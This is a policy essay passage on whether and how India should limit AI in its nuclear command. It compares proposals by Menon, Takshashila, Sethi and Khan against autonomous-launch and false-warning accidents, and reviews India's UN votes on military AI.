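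### Menon's proposal and Karnad's reply

In a May 2023 opinion article for ThePrint, *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch*, Prakash Menon called on India to make a different kind of promise by declaring publicly that AI would not launch its nuclear weapons autonomously.

Bharat Karnad, in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, called the advice foolish and dangerous. Karnad served on India's first National Security Advisory Board and has long wanted a larger arsenal, including tested thermonuclear weapons. He argues that nobody yet knows the full military uses of AI and that India should not bargain away a capability before acquiring it. He thinks India did this when it signed the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which left it only the more expensive option of testing underground. He thinks it did so again in 1998, when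 it announced a moratorium on tests although, in his view, its hydrogen bomb had failed. He also doubts that other countries would follow India's moral example.

Karnad responds to a much broader proposal than the one in Menon's title. He describes Menon as urging India to renounce AI throughout its nuclear forces and their supporting infrastructure. A declaration against autonomous launch would still let India use AI to sort satellite images, guide missiles or detect intruders in its networks, and would preserve most of the options Karnad wants to protect.

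A better objection to the narrow declaration is that a country might need automatic retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. The Diplomat's *South Asia’s Nuclear Dilemma in the Age of the Intelligent Bomb* (2023) describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which ran the launch process automatically unless a human operator shut it down. India has a safer alternative. In January 2003, its cabinet approved alternate chains of command so that surviving officials could order retaliation. They might also make mistakes, but they would have time to find out what had happened.

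### Takshashila's proposal on autonomous weapons

In November 2025 the Takshashila Institution recommended that no country use lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in its nuclear forces. The proposal is unsigned, and there is no evidence that Ramanathan wrote it. Madhavan's June 2025 paper also favours limits on weapons that loiter for long periods, but that similarity does not establish that she wrote the proposal.

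The proposal's risk table rates fully autonomous nuclear weapons as "unacceptable" but semi-autonomous ones as only "high" risk, alongside drone swarms. For high-risk systems, the Takshashila Institution wants people to control the whole process, from identifying a target to striking it, and to be able to stop it at any point. It therefore seems to consider these systems acceptable under strict conditions.

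The document gives two definitions of LAWS, and whether the table fits the nuclear ban depends on which one applies. Its list of terms defines LAWS as weapons that can select targets and use lethal force without human oversight. A semi-autonomous nuclear weapon can operate only with human oversight, so this definition excludes it and the "high" rating is consistent with the ban. But the first article asks India to promote a wider definition that includes weapons with autonomous functions even when a person oversees them. Under that definition, a semi-autonomous nuclear weapon could count as a LAWS, and the ban would forbid something the table appears to allow.

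The wider definition makes sense because Madhavan's narrower one covers only weapons that need no final authorisation from a person. A government could escape rules based on the narrower definition by having someone give that authorisation. But the wider definition covers too much in nuclear policy, because even an old ballistic missile steers itself after launch. The institution could keep the wider definition for conventional weapons and add a separate rule that no machine may choose a nuclear target or begin a launch.

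### Autonomous launch and false warnings

Two hypothetical accidents show what these remedies can and cannot prevent. In one, software launches a nuclear missile without an order. In the other, software reports a nonexistent attack, and a prime minister orders retaliation.

Menon's declaration and Takshashila's ban would forbid the first but do little about the second, because a human made the decision. Conventional weapons have already failed in a similar way. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that American Patriot air defences shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, reportedly had too little time to check its recommendations.

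Unlike a requirement for human control, a no-first-use pledge would allow a machine to retaliate automatically after a nuclear attack. But a government that really waits for nuclear explosions before launching its own weapons cannot start a nuclear war over a false radar track. If the false report is of an explosion, officials can telephone the city to check.

Some of the seven measures Sethi proposes would help with the second accident. She would put an air gap (no electronic connection) between the launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. This would keep a false alarm from triggering a launch automatically, although an officer could still pass the alarm on by telephone. She would also give people more chances to slow the process, and might forbid AI from drawing up policy options for leaders. Without that ban, a leader who chooses from a machine's list of three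 responses may never think of a fourth, such as waiting.

Sethi also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons for nuclear delivery, protection of command networks from cyberattacks and corrupted data, and secure crisis communications. She thinks governments could take all these steps alone if they were reasonably open about them, but she accepts that outsiders could not verify promises of human control.

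Khan would intervene earlier, while a clash between India and Pakistan is still conventional. She wants both countries to reaffirm human control over nuclear launch and to agree informally not to launch cyberattacks on networks close to nuclear command. Under her "pause-and-verify" rule, an automated air-defence system would need a second confirmation before it attacked additional targets during an ambiguous alert. The rule would be less risky than a general delay because the system could still fire at the first target. The confirmation should come from a different sensor, since the same software would probably repeat its mistake.

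She also proposes a hotline for drone incidents. A similar hotline would have been useful in March 2022, when India took two days to acknowledge its stray BrahMos missile, but only if it also covered missiles.

| Remedy | Software launches without an order | Leaders believe a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| No first use, with survivable forces on low alert | Does not rule out automatic retaliation | Lets leaders wait for an explosion |
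| Menon's declaration | Forbids it | No direct effect |
| Takshashila's nuclear ban | Forbids it | Little effect |
| Sethi's air gap and limits on AI advice | Blocks the electronic route | Gives people more chance to question the warning |
| Khan's pause-and-verify rule | Applies only to air defence | May catch an error before it reaches leaders |

### India's position on military AI

India has now said most of what Menon wanted. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray*, Ray (2025) told a UN General Assembly committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Indian diplomats repeated this at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 (Government of India, *Statement by India*, 2026).

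The promise of human control covers the decision but not the information behind it. The 2022 American nuclear review, which Saalman quotes in her study for SIPRI (2026), promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends human control to warnings and advice, where the second accident begins. Britain and France use similar wording.

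India has been reluctant to accept such wording from others. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025, demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear-armed states to put this into published policies and doctrines. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

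India abstained from the vote. Its diplomats said in *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2025) that the subject needed more discussion, that states did not agree on what some of the concepts meant, and that AI might improve nuclear command. They also objected to stigmatising a whole technology.

Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, interprets the abstention as a demand for a more inclusive process that considers nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a demand would be typical of India, but its diplomats did not give it as a reason. Their stated reasons suggest that India wants to keep the option of using AI in warning and decision support. The vote is a poor test of who accepts human control because the United States, Britain and France all voted against the resolution.

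According to SIPRI, India has also not joined the declarations from REAIM, a series of intergovernmental conferences on responsible military AI, and neither has China. Sixty countries signed the September 2024 statement in Seoul, which affirmed human control where AI is used in nuclear command. Sethi writes that the only nuclear-weapon states among them were the United States, Britain and France.

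India is more willing to support general texts. It voted for a separate 2025 resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (Government of India, *India's Explanations of Vote*, 2025). On LAWS, Ray said India supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulating the rest. He did not call for a binding treaty, which Madhavan says India had previously called premature.

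In the February 2026 statement, Indian diplomats also said that weapons on hair-trigger alert carry unacceptable risks and called for urgent steps to take them off it. Taking weapons off hair-trigger alert would do more to protect leaders from a false warning than India's promise about human decisions. The call would be more persuasive if India explained the 12 warheads that SIPRI believes it has mounted on missiles.
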